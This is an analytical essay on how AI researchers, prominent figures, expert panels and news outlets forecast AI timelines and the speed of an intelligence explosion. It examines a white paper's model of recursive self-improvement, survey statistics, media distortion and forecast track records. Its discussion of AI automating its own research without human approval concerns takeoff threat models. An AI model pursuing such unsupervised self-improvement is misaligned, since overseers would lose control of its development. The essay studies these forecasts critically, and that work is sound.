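Amodei's one to two years is a timeline, and it is much earlier than the survey's central forecast, which put the automation of AI researchers later than HLMI and so after 2047. Hassabis also has a short timeline, but he is openly unsure about takeoff. He gives a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2030, while LEAP's spring 2026 forecast implied about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. On whether AI can improve itself without people, he would fit with the 24% of survey respondents who thought the argument for an intelligence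 explosion had about an even chance of being correct.

LeCun's view is close to that of the 47% of respondents who gave that argument a probability of 40% or less, although he has not given a figure. Naam's claim that an explosion is not imminent is compatible with nearly every survey answer, because the typical respondent expected HLMI to be more than twenty years away.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan's views mostly can't be compared with the survey results. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, and argue that people and organisations will take time to adapt. Their forecast about adaptation concerns the effects of AI, and would hold even if AI became superhuman inside a company within months. The survey question closest to their subject is about the speed of global technological progress, but they gave no probability for it.

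### Company leaders and the LEAP panel

The best-known comparison between company leaders and experts in general comes from LEAP, an expert panel. Murphy and colleagues concluded that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts "fall far short" of the leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

Murphy and colleagues inferred the gap from panelists' forecasts on particular subjects, without putting LEAP's questions to the leaders. For example, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical questions that each carried a $1 million prize. Someone who expected superintelligence by 2029 would have put the chance close to 100%. Wladawsky-Berger (2025), summarising the results, reports that even the most optimistic quarter of the experts averaged about 81%, and the least optimistic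 quarter about 30%.

This is good evidence that most panelists did not share the leaders' timelines in 2025. The gap is too large for the wording of a single question to explain, and it appears across many subjects. It also doesn't depend on the flawed 23% figure for rapid progress, which Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* used to illustrate the gap.

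It is weak evidence about takeoff, though. A panelist might have given a low probability for 2040 because they expected AI to reach human level in 2045 and then improve explosively. A gap between leaders and panelists also doesn't show which side is right. AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026, and in November a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved another, the Riemann hypothesis. A quarter of the panel had thought that kind of result unlikely in the next fifteen years.

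### Three years between the answers

Eight of the twelve statements in the table date from the autumn of 2026, while the AI researchers' answers about takeoff date from October 2023. Some of the apparent difference between the prominent figures and their field could be due to views changing between 2023 and 2026.

The prominent figures changed their minds in that time, some within weeks. Early in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away, but by November he expected it by 2030. Lifland and colleagues all came to expect an AI that can replace human AI researchers in 2027. Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* on experts who now thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year.

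METR's November estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate set off much of this. METR had spent three months inside the company, and attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that the estimate put the acceleration five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the fast-takeoff scenario some of them had written. Mowshowitz also expects faster progress than he used to, but still puts the chance of an AI that can take over AI research in 2027 at under 50%. He complains that many people should have changed their forecasts months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing this pace.

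Nobody knows whether ordinary AI researchers have changed their views as much. In the 2023 survey, the expected date for HLMI moved much earlier, while the takeoff medians barely changed. If both patterns continued, researchers today would have much shorter timelines than in 2023 and about the same view of what happens after HLMI. But those surveys came before anyone had measured AI speeding up AI research, and such measurements might change researchers' views of takeoff.

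Timelines can be compared more fairly, because LEAP's experts gave their median date of 2050 for AGI in April and May 2026, a few months after Amodei and Hassabis spoke. Differences in definition can't account for a gap of twenty years or more, so company heads and the panel really did disagree about timelines, at least until the spring of 2026. No comparison of views on takeoff speed uses answers that both sides gave in the same year.

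### The September 2026 white paper

The white paper on intelligence explosions, published on 28 September 2026, appears to solve many of these problems. It is recent and about takeoff speed rather than timelines, and its 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. 董 describes it as Hinton's first paper on recursive self-improvement.

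Chan and colleagues' two main claims are that AI is on track to automate most, and possibly all, AI research within a few years, and that this could trigger an intelligence explosion. To support the first claim, they cite Anthropic's estimate that the share of its research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. They also extend METR's trend, in which the length of the tasks AI can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024. If that continues, by mid-2028 AI will handle research projects that last several months.

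The second claim depends on whether extra research labour outweighs the growing difficulty of research. In an appendix, Chan and colleagues write A for the quality of AI software and E for the amount of research labour, and assume that A grows at a rate of A^(1−β) × E^λ. Here λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how much harder improvements become to find as the software gets better. Once AI does all the research, better software supplies more labour, so E rises in proportion to A. The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so each improvement makes the next one come sooner if λ is larger than β.

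Averaging estimates from three areas of AI research gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. The difference of 0.39 means that each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. Chan and colleagues set the first doubling at 4.5 months, based on recent gains in training efficiency. Progress would be ten times as fast after about eight and a half doublings, and nine doublings would take about 17 months, which is where their figure of a year and a half comes from.

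The result is very sensitive to that difference of 0.39. If λ were 1.11 instead of 1.40, the same calculation would give five years instead of a year and a half. The ratio of λ to β would then be 1.1, which is within the 90% range for all three areas of research (0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71, and 1.07 to 3.21), though only just for the third.

The calculation also assumes that AI companies can keep shortening each round of improvement. By the ninth doubling, software quality would have to double in about two weeks, while training a leading model can now take three months or more. Companies can improve a model without retraining it from scratch, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far that can go. If the doublings never stopped, the equation would reach infinite progress after about 19 months, less than two months after the tenfold mark, though Chan and colleagues acknowledge that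 it breaks down at such extremes. Ord shows that such runaway growth is impossible unless the time each round of the feedback loop takes falls rapidly towards zero.

The paper hedges its second claim a good deal, calling the evidence "preliminary and sometimes mixed". It says that a software-driven explosion may be impossible if the computing power needed for experiments grows in proportion to the largest training runs, and that nobody has the data to settle whether it does. It warns that the estimates of λ and β come from years when companies were also adding computing power very quickly, so they may credit software with gains that the extra chips made possible. It also accepts that AI has not yet raised productivity enough to start an explosion, but says newer systems are probably getting close.

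The white paper never gives a probability that an intelligence explosion will happen. A researcher who thought one 30% likely could consistently have signed it, as could one who thought it 90% likely. The median answer in the 2023 survey was in the "about even chance" range, so most respondents would have accepted the paper's central claim that an explosion is possible and deserves preparation. The paper is therefore poor evidence that eminent scientists expect a faster takeoff than their field does.

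### What a list of signers can show

Even if the 22 authors had agreed on a high probability, a reader could not tell from their number how common their view is. About 20,000 people published at leading AI venues in 2022. The organisers could have produced the same list whether 5% or 95% of these people believed that an intelligence explosion was likely, since even 5% would be 1,000 people. To tell these cases apart, a reader would need to know how many people the organisers approached and how many refused.

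A refusal is also hard to interpret. Someone might decline because they think an explosion is far-fetched, they agree but dislike the policy proposals, their employer objects, or they are busy. People the organisers never approached have expressed no opinion. A 15% response rate is a serious problem for a survey, but readers at least know how many answers are missing.

Joint statements also share signers. Seven of the white paper's 22 authors, including Hinton, Bengio and Dawn Song, had co-written *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* with others in *Science* in 2024. Another of the seven, Sören Mindermann, also co-wrote Mindermann, McGurk and colleagues (2025), which built on another joint warning from 2024. In that warning, scientists including Turing Award winners suggested a "red line" against AI that improves itself without explicit human approval and help. Treating these three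 documents as the views of three separate groups of experts would count some people more than once.

The red line is also limited as evidence because people with very different forecasts can support it. One person might want it because they expect a takeoff within months, and another because they think there is a 2% chance of one and consider that too high. Joint statements mostly call for action, so they generally share this limitation.

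The signers' jobs matter too, though not in a simple way. At least five of the 22 work for companies that develop AI: Pachocki, Horvitz, Clark, Song (also a Meta vice president) and the economist Anton Korinek (who lists Anthropic alongside his university). Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, notes that the authors wrote in a personal capacity, so the paper doesn't commit OpenAI or Anthropic to anything. Several others work at institutes that study the risks of advanced AI and would matter less if an explosion were impossible.

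A few signers are enough to disprove the claim that serious scientists dismiss the idea of an intelligence explosion. The chief scientist of OpenAI and two of the three deep-learning laureates have put their names to a paper that takes it seriously.

### Why prominent people may differ from their field

Academic eminence alone doesn't seem to make people expect a fast takeoff. In surveys that included this comparison, the most-cited researchers gave answers close to everyone else's or predicted a slightly slower takeoff. The difference between prominent figures and survey respondents probably has more to do with how people become famous for their views on AI, and with what they do for a living.

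One possible cause is that the public rewards bold claims. In the 2023 survey, 9% of respondents thought the explosion argument quite likely to be correct, and 23% thought it quite unlikely. If people with either of these strong opinions were five times as likely as the rest to become well known for their views, their share would rise from 32% of researchers to 70% of the famous voices. The share who thought the chance about even would fall from 24% to about 11%. The audience would see two confident camps, although most of the field was somewhere in between. The factor of five is invented, but a smaller one would distort the debate in the same direction.

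The most obvious reason to doubt company heads' forecasts is that they may have a financial motive. A leader who persuades investors that AI will soon improve itself can raise more money to build it. But a leader who describes self-improving AI as dangerous also invites regulation and may frighten customers. Christiano's forecasts are hard to explain by financial interest. He recently joined OpenAI's board, but he argued in his interview, speaking as a private citizen, that AI companies should pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models from theft. A company is unlikely to ask its board to promote such a pause.

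Social surroundings may matter as much as money. Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, argues that the leading companies and the competitive AI scene in San Francisco amplify any worry about AI. He recalls loud warnings in 2023 and 2024 about risks that didn't arrive on the predicted schedule. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, says almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about an intelligence explosion, though he doubts that this is the right debate to have. People who keep hearing about the same scenario may come to find it more likely without learning anything new. But people in San Francisco may also be discussing it because they are the first to see it coming, which neither Lambert nor Smith can rule out.

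The strongest reply to the charge of bias is that the heads of AI companies may have better information than outsiders. They see models months before the public does, and they know how much work their own systems are doing. If they expect faster progress than outsiders do, this may be the simplest explanation.

METR tested part of this reply when it visited Anthropic. As an outside organisation, it found that AI was speeding up the work, as insiders had said. The people who then changed their forecasts, such as Kokotajlo and Patel, mostly don't work for AI companies. They did so when the information became public, which suggests that much of the earlier gap came from differences in what people knew.

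However, they were all reacting to the same rough estimate, so their changes are not separate confirmation. If the estimate is wrong, they will all be wrong.

Private knowledge also doesn't cover takeoff itself, because no company has been through one yet. Hassabis has access to the same sort of internal evidence as Amodei, and he considers it an open question whether the self-improvement loop can run without people.

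### Selection among sceptics

Selection also affects which sceptics the public hears. Naam wrote his essay after a long private argument about self-improvement with Smith, who persuaded him to write down his side and published it on his blog. Smith has since described himself as increasingly doubtful about the whole debate. How the essay came about doesn't weaken Naam's arguments, but its publication is no better evidence of what researchers think than the white paper's list of authors is.

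Some well-known sceptics are known mainly for their work on other subjects. Smith introduces Naam as someone who foresaw the fall in the price of solar power and batteries. Steven Pinker, a psychologist famous for books on language and human nature, argued against "AI doom" in a long essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). Readers may reasonably start by trusting such people because of their records on other subjects, but those records don't show that they know how AI research works.

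Sceptics have stakes as well. LeCun's start-up is betting that language models will not lead to human-level AI, and it would fall far behind if they led a rapid takeoff. Kapoor and Narayanan have a book and a reputation that depend partly on AI turning out less dramatic than its promoters claim. Public figures who have spent years on either side would find it embarrassing to switch, although some did in 2026.

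Where people work doesn't reliably predict their views either. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) quotes two professors with very different reactions to Anthropic's figures. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who also runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, called fully autonomous self-improvement probably the worst idea in human history. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, pointed out that people have used AI models to help build the next ones for years, and said that experiments in letting AI train AI had brought minor improvements rather than creative leaps. A reporter could easily find one worried academic and one calm one, so quoting them side by side doesn't mean that academics are evenly divided.

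In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) favours what he calls responsible scepticism, which accepts that AI is improving rapidly but doubts that superintelligence is about to transform the world. He thinks even the best arguments for his own side show at most that the other side is wrong about speed and scale. By his account, well-informed sceptics and believers disagree mainly about takeoff, and much less about whether AI will come to do a large part of AI research.

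Williams has recently had Pinker and Narayanan on his podcast, and Patel has had Christiano and Kokotajlo on his. Each host roughly shares the expectations of most of his guests named here. Someone who listened only to Williams's show would get a very different idea of what experts believe from someone who listened only to Patel's.

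## How news coverage selects and reports opinion

Most people learn what experts think about AI takeoff from news reports rather than from researcher surveys or long podcasts. A report can show what one person said, but it is a poor guide to how many experts agree. Reporters rely on a small group of people, many of them from AI companies, and headlines often leave out a forecast's conditions and probabilities.

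### Who appears in AI news

The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford, has published two studies of AI news coverage. The first, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, found that nearly 60% of articles were about companies' products, announcements and initiatives. The second, *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, counted how often major news outlets mentioned the 150 most-cited AI academics in the UK and the 150 in the US. Barakat (2024) examined the New York Times in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*. The newest figures come from *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), a report by the media-monitoring company CARMA on 6,006 articles.

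| Analysis | Coverage | What it counted | Share from industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters Institute, 2018 | Six UK outlets over eight months | Distinct sources | 33% (academics 17%) |
| Reuters Institute, 2019 | 114 UK and US outlets, 1980 to 2019 | Mentions of 300 highly cited academics | 65% went to the 16% with company ties |
| Barakat | New York Times, January to March 2024 | People quoted | 67% |
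| Sanchis | 500 outlets in 45 markets, January to June 2026 | Leading commentators | 55% were executives (academics 14%) |

Each analysis counted something different, so the apparent rise in industry's share since 2018 doesn't establish a trend. Barakat doesn't give the number of articles, and the executives CARMA counted seem to include the heads of banks and drug companies that merely use AI. None of the four analyses looked separately at stories about self-improvement, where the mix of voices could be different.

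The academics who appear in the news are also unrepresentative of their field. In the Reuters Institute count, the ten most-mentioned academics in each country received at least 70% of the mentions, while more than half of the 300 received none. Citation counts did not predict how often an academic was mentioned. Academics with company ties were mentioned far more often, although the causation could run the other way if companies hire academics who are already well known.

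Journalists told the institute that the same names recur because finding a new source takes time, and the new person may say nothing quotable. Some reporters also admitted reusing quotes from other outlets' articles. Ten stories quoting the same scientist may therefore come from a single interview, so it is a mistake to count them as ten signs of agreement.

Coverage is just as uneven among company heads. Sanchis found that, of the coverage given to the ten most visible chief executives, 30% went to Elon Musk, 28% to Sam Altman, 17% to Dario Amodei and 3% to Demis Hassabis. Altman has written that the takeoff has started, and Amodei that AI may soon build its own successor, while Hassabis doubts that anyone knows whether the self-improvement loop can run without people. Altman and Amodei together received about fifteen times as much coverage as Hassabis. Much of it was about fundraising,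 lawsuits and military contracts, so the gap doesn't show that editors prefer bold forecasts, but it does mean that readers saw the least of Hassabis, who was the least certain of the three.

Barakat found that the New York Times tended to call company insiders "experts" when they explained what a technology could do, but called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". These labels could easily lead a reader to take the insiders' view as the normal one and the professor's as dissent.

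### What becomes a headline

Alarming stories seem to attract more readers. In 2023 a Guardian journalist said an article on worst-case AI scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as one on best cases, according to Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*. That is only one pair of articles, and everyday coverage is less apocalyptic than the anecdote suggests. For *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 31,252 articles from six countries and found that social, economic and environmental risks were the most common kind.

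When a survey covers dozens of subjects, the most alarming one tends to make the headline. Gizmodo put human extinction in its headline about the 2023 survey of AI researchers, but reported further down that the overwhelming feeling among respondents was "Uncertainty".

Details can also change between a paper and a news story. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* gave 5% as the survey's mean estimate of the risk of extinction or a similar disaster, but Grace gives 5% as the median. A few very high answers can raise a mean without moving a median, so the two aren't interchangeable. CARMA gives inconsistent figures for chief executives, who are "almost half" of all commentators in its summary but 30% in its chart.

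Headlines can also drop the conditions attached to a warning. When Hinton, Bengio and twenty others published their white paper in September 2026, Axios gave its story two headlines. The version for search engines and social media, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, by Olson (2026), kept the "if". In the version at the top of the article, AI pioneers "warn of an 'intelligence explosion'". Both are fair descriptions of a warning, but someone who saw only the second could think that the pioneers had predicted an explosion, though their paper gives no probability for one.

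### The claim that 53% expect an intelligence explosion

The 2023 survey is also the source of a claim that most machine learning researchers think an intelligence explosion is at least 50% likely. The claim goes back at least to 21 March 2025, when Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) gave the share as 53% in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* The Future of Life Institute, the campaign group that Anthony Aguirre runs, published the piece.

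The 53% figure combines the respondents who said the argument for an intelligence explosion was "quite likely" to be correct (9%), "likely" (20%) or had an "about even chance" (24%). But the "about even chance" option covered probabilities from 41% to 60%, so some who chose it may have put the probability below 50%. Only 29% of respondents chose an option above 60%.

The share who meant 50% or more must be between 29% and 53%. If answers within the middle option were spread evenly, it would be about 42%. If everyone who chose that option meant exactly 50%, the published figure would be right. But it would then be equally true that 71% of researchers think an explosion is no more than 50% likely, because 24% chose "about even" and 47% chose something lower, and a headline with that figure would give readers the opposite impression.

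The claim is also weak because only 299 people answered this question, so the majority could be due to chance. They were judging whether a feedback loop "could" speed up technology tenfold, not whether it would. Hastings-Woodhouse quotes that wording in the next sentence and later says it remains unclear whether an explosion is likely, but anyone who copies only the percentage leaves out both qualifications.

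AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* had already added up the same three options, reporting that 54% of respondents chose "about even" or one of the two higher answers. This wording is accurate because it keeps the name of the middle option. Changing "about even" to "at least 50%" introduced the error.

A better report would give the whole distribution, which takes only one sentence. *Intelligence explosion* (2018), an encyclopedia-style entry on a blog, did this for the survey's first round, reporting that 12% said quite likely, 17% likely, 21% about even, 24% unlikely and 26% quite unlikely. Readers can see from these figures that 29% chose "likely" or "quite likely", the two options above 60%, the same share as in 2023. The total for the top three options rose from 50% to 53%, but the whole increase came from "about even" and was small enough to be chance. A reporter who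 looked only at that total might have written that researchers were coming round to the idea.

### Twenty-five interviews reported as a survey

In May 2026, Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* summarized the interviews by Field and colleagues in one sentence. It called them a survey of "AI experts" in which 23 of 25 said automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, and 20 called that automation a severe and urgent risk.

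The second figure is correct. The first seems to come from the finding that only two participants clearly rejected the idea of recursive self-improvement, but not rejecting an idea is different from asserting it. Of the 25 participants, 16 doubted that growth would be explosive, while a reader of Semafor's sentence would probably guess that almost none did.

Semafor deserves credit for stating that only 25 people were interviewed, since many reports would have said just "experts". But "survey" suggests a sample meant to represent a larger group, and the interviewers had deliberately looked for people who already knew the subject. A sentence of about the same length would have been much closer to the findings: "In interviews with 25 researchers, most saw automated AI research as a severe risk, but most also doubted that it would lead to explosive growth."

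The item also repeated a researcher's remark to another publication, IEEE Spectrum, that self-improving systems were "right around the corner", but didn't name the researcher. Journalists described this kind of recycling to the Reuters Institute.

### "Experts say" superintelligence may arrive next year

On 19 November 2026, the military news site Defense One ran Croxton's story under a headline that began with the quotation "I was seriously wrong", followed by the statement that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive "as soon as next year". Readers who stop at the headline don't learn who the experts are or how many there are.

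Two people with such views would be enough to make the headline true, and at least two had made them public that month. A round-up that Mowshowitz published the day before covers the AI Futures Project, Dwarkesh Patel, Paul Christiano and some others who had changed their views after METR's report on Anthropic. Christiano, an AI researcher on OpenAI's board, gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers didn't slow down. Patel, a podcaster, thought it plausible "as early as next year". It isn't clear from the headline whether they were among Croxton's experts.

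Christiano thought superintelligence would more likely than not arrive after 2027, and Patel's main forecast was for 2030. "As soon as" refers to the earliest date that a forecaster takes seriously, which can be decades before the date they consider most likely. Hastings-Woodhouse used a similar phrase in 2025, writing that Hinton and Bengio expected superintelligence in "as little as five years". A headline with either phrase could describe a forecaster who gives a 5% chance for next year and a 50% chance for 2045, or one who is almost sure about next year.

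The quotation in the headline points to another selection effect. Reporters rarely cover people who haven't changed their minds. If ten forecasters moved their dates earlier and a thousand kept theirs, the story would be about the ten. Mowshowitz's round-up has a section on the many sceptics, but a sceptic unmoved by METR's findings had no new forecast to report.

News coverage swings more than expert opinion does. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project expected things to go somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*. By November, his group's dates had moved earlier again. Someone who read only the headlines could think that experts in general had become more relaxed in January and then alarmed in the autumn. But the January story came from one small group, which was also prominent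 in the debate behind the autumn coverage.

### Balance by extremes

Reporters often try to be fair by quoting one person from each side. In coverage of AI takeoff speed, this can misrepresent the field's views even if both quotes are accurate.

When the 2023 survey asked how likely the explosion argument was to be correct, 9% of respondents were in the top group, 23% were in the bottom group, and 68% were in the three groups between them. If a reporter interviewed one respondent from the top group, who said 90%, and one from the bottom group, who said 10%, readers would see two confident camps of apparently equal size.

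If the reporter had picked two respondents at random, the chance of getting one from each end would have been about 4%, and the chance that both came from the middle three groups would have been 46%. With each answer counted as the midpoint of its range, two random respondents would differ by 29 points on average, rather than 80.

The article quotes one person from each extreme, which also hides that strong doubters outnumbered strong believers by about five to two.

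Researchers do still disagree. The middle three groups span 21% to 80%, and someone at 25% has a real disagreement with someone at 75%. Quoting people with strong views is also a good way to explain the arguments, because they have usually thought about them the most. Reporters can easily fix the problem by saying how common each view is, or by quoting a third person who puts the chance at about 40% and explains what would change their mind.

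### Coverage that handles disagreement well

TIME's August 2026 article *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) framed the subject carefully. The summary under its headline was: "The people building AI fear progress will soon accelerate violently. Should we believe them?" This attributes the fear to a particular group with an obvious stake and leaves open whether they are right. "Experts fear" would have hidden who was afraid and that they had a stake.

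Scientific American's critical article on the 2023 survey usefully included people who had not taken part and whose views were therefore missing from the survey's percentages. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually answer strangers who email asking her to do more work. She guessed that the survey would attract more junior people. The organisers' check partly supports her guess, since researchers with at least 1,000 citations were less likely to reply. Mitchell also pointed out that the survey had not recruited from the main conferences on AI ethics.

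Reporters can more simply describe the disagreement without numbers. Another Scientific American article said that some researchers think a lack of understanding of intelligence will delay human-level AI, while others expect it in a few years, with rapid advances afterwards. This gives readers a reason for the disagreement, which a pair of opposing quotes often doesn't, but "some" and "others" could each mean 5% of the field or 95%.

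### Whether coverage changes what researchers say

If researchers get their ideas about takeoff from the news, surveys of them partly measure news coverage. This is plausible because most AI researchers don't study takeoff, and someone without a settled view may answer with whatever they have read recently. Survey results that match the coverage would then seem to confirm it independently, even though they came from it.

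There is little direct evidence on whether news coverage influences AI researchers' opinions. Allaham and colleagues cite earlier research showing that coverage influences public opinion, especially about new technologies, but researchers have other sources of information. Even the public doesn't simply follow the media. Sanchis found that the share of people who trust AI rose from 26% to 30% between 2025 and 2026, while signs of trust in news coverage declined.

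The large surveys suggest that news coverage had little effect, if any, on researchers' views about takeoff, at least until October 2023. News about AI surged after ChatGPT launched, yet researchers' answers about an intelligence explosion hardly changed. They did come to expect human-level AI much sooner, but they had used ChatGPT as well as read about it, so the surveys can't separate the effect of the technology from that of the coverage.

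Public debate clearly has some influence on prominent voices. Patel says he changed his mind over three months in which he argued about superintelligence on and off his podcast and watched AI improve at tasks whose results are easy to check. He then published his new view, which other people read. If several commentators influence one another in this way, their forecasts can converge even if none of them has found new evidence.

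Coverage could also affect who answers a survey. A researcher who has read that a survey exaggerates the risk of extinction may delete the next invitation, while one who is worried about that risk may be more eager to reply. The average answer would then change even if no researcher's opinion had changed.

An experiment could measure how much news coverage influences survey answers. The Expert Survey already assigns its questions at random, so its organisers could show half the respondents a recent news story about an intelligence explosion before asking everyone how likely one is. A large gap between the two halves' answers would mean that many researchers hold their views on takeoff so loosely that one article can change them.

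## How accurate each source has been

Nobody can score forecasts of takeoff speed yet, because no takeoff has finished. But many of the same people have also predicted test scores, company revenues and mathematical proofs, and some of those predictions can now be checked. Expert panels and superforecasters have mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests of its abilities, while the best-known advocates of fast progress have tended to predict dates that were too early.

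METR's November 2026 estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic was also higher than most forecasters had expected, although most of the evidence behind it isn't public.

### Panels and tournaments

LEAP's clearest miss was about programming. In late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panelists to predict the best AI score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

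That looks like five years of expected progress in a few weeks, but the set had only 15 problems. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that when the panelists answered, the four leading models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five. A model that solves a third of such problems on average will often solve as few as three out of 15 or as many as seven, and luck tends to raise the best score by any model, which is what the question asked about.

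The panel's forecast of AI's time horizon went out of date almost as quickly. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours, and the median superforecaster 3.5. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

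At the recent pace of one doubling every four months, AI would have gained the remaining 18 minutes in about two weeks. METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, so the panel's figure was very probably too low.

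LEAP's forecast of a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 also looks low. If the chance were the same every year, the forecast would imply only about a 7% chance by September 2026, when AI first solved one. That could be luck, but this forecast fits the pattern of the other two.

These three misses probably make the panel look more pessimistic about AI progress than it is. A forecast for 2030 or 2040 can be settled before then only if AI does better than expected. If the panelists were too optimistic in other forecasts, nobody will find out until the deadline.

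Questions with a fixed date avoid this problem. In 2022 the institute ran a tournament on existential risks, in which superforecasters and subject experts also predicted AI's scores on three benchmarks. When the institute checked the results in 2025, both groups' predictions had been too low on all three. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the experts had given a 21% chance to the result that AI achieved, and the superforecasters 9%. The figures were 25% and 7% on MMLU, which covers general knowledge, and 44% and 20% on QuALITY, a reading comprehension test. AI also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given a 9% chance to this happening by 2025, and the superforecasters 2%.

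Superforecasters usually do well by assuming the world will change slowly, which would explain why they did worse than the experts here. They may have adjusted since. In the 2026 time-horizon survey, the median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour tasks by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030.

### The AI Digest's survey for 2025

The most complete record of accuracy comes from a survey by the website AI Digest, in which 421 mostly junior people forecast what AI would do by the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

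| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: open-ended machine learning problems (1 = human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software faults | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard maths problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
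| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters did well on benchmarks, where two forecasts were nearly exact, two were too low and one was too high. They did badly on revenue. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but Epoch AI calculates that with the correct figure, $6.4 billion, people who expected revenue to triple would still have forecast only about $19 billion.

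The group's benchmark forecasts mostly weren't too high, which suggests that its short timelines didn't come from a habit of exaggerating. Over a year of benchmark results, members with timelines beyond 2030 scored slightly better than those with shorter timelines, but the difference was small enough to be chance.

Staff of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, also took part. The group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, by Eli Lifland, lists three of them, in 10th, 16th and 41st (Daniel Kokotajlo) place out of 413. These are good results, but the list includes only staff who agreed to be named, and people with poor scores had less reason to agree. All three did worst on a question where they had expected too much progress.

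### Researchers' milestone dates

The surveys of AI researchers include dozens of smaller milestones, and the predicted dates for some of them have passed or are close. Grace and colleagues count a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could build a system to do it within a year if it chose to. A lab might never try, which makes the forecasts hard to score, so the last column below is a rough judgement, not an official result.

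| Survey | Task | 50% chance by | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Write a high-school essay | 2026 | ChatGPT could do it in late 2022 |
| 2016 | Drive a truck | 2027 | Driverless trucks have run on a few US routes since 2025 |
| 2023 | Fine-tune a language model unaided | 2028 or earlier | AI agents were doing similar work by 2026 |
| 2023 | Build a payment website from scratch | 2028 or earlier | Within reach of coding agents by 2026 |
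| 2023 | Solve a Millennium Prize Problem | After 2033 | Solved in September 2026 |

The researchers' forecasts were too late for essays and much too late for mathematics. Their forecast for trucks may turn out to be about right or a little early. Their forecasts for the coding tasks were better than they look in the table, because a date by which researchers see a 50% chance of success should turn out to be too late about half the time.

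Respondents in the 2022 and 2023 rounds gave later dates than the 2016 respondents for 15 of the 18 tasks included in the 2016 survey. Given what AI has done since, some of those revisions were probably in the wrong direction. Between 2022 and 2023, the average date for 32 tasks moved a year earlier. More than a year passed between those rounds, so the expected wait shrank by over two years.

None of this tests the researchers' takeoff figures. The closest thing to a test is their forecast of a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027. If HLMI doesn't arrive by then, that will barely count against the forecast, which implied a 90% chance of that outcome.

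### Six dated predictions by prominent people

The table has one prediction from each of six people or teams. Picking out famous people's worst guesses would be unfair, so the table includes only predictions that had a number or a yes-or-no outcome, fell due in 2025 or 2026, and have a result to compare them with. Three came from people who were arguing that AI would advance quickly, and three from people who expected less progress. Many other predictions would meet the same conditions, so the table can't show anyone's success rate.

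| Who | Prediction | Due | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | AI will be writing 90% of code | September 2025 | Over 90% at Anthropic in September 2026 | Too early |
| Elon Musk | AI will probably be smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Leading models still failed an ordinary office test in November 2026 | Too early |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | Path of AI progress in *AI 2027* | End of 2025 | 65% to 75% of the predicted pace | Too fast |
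| Paul Christiano | 8% chance of gold at the maths Olympiad | July 2025 | Achieved | Too slow |
| Gary Marcus | No artificial general intelligence in 2025 | End of 2025 | None arrived | Right |
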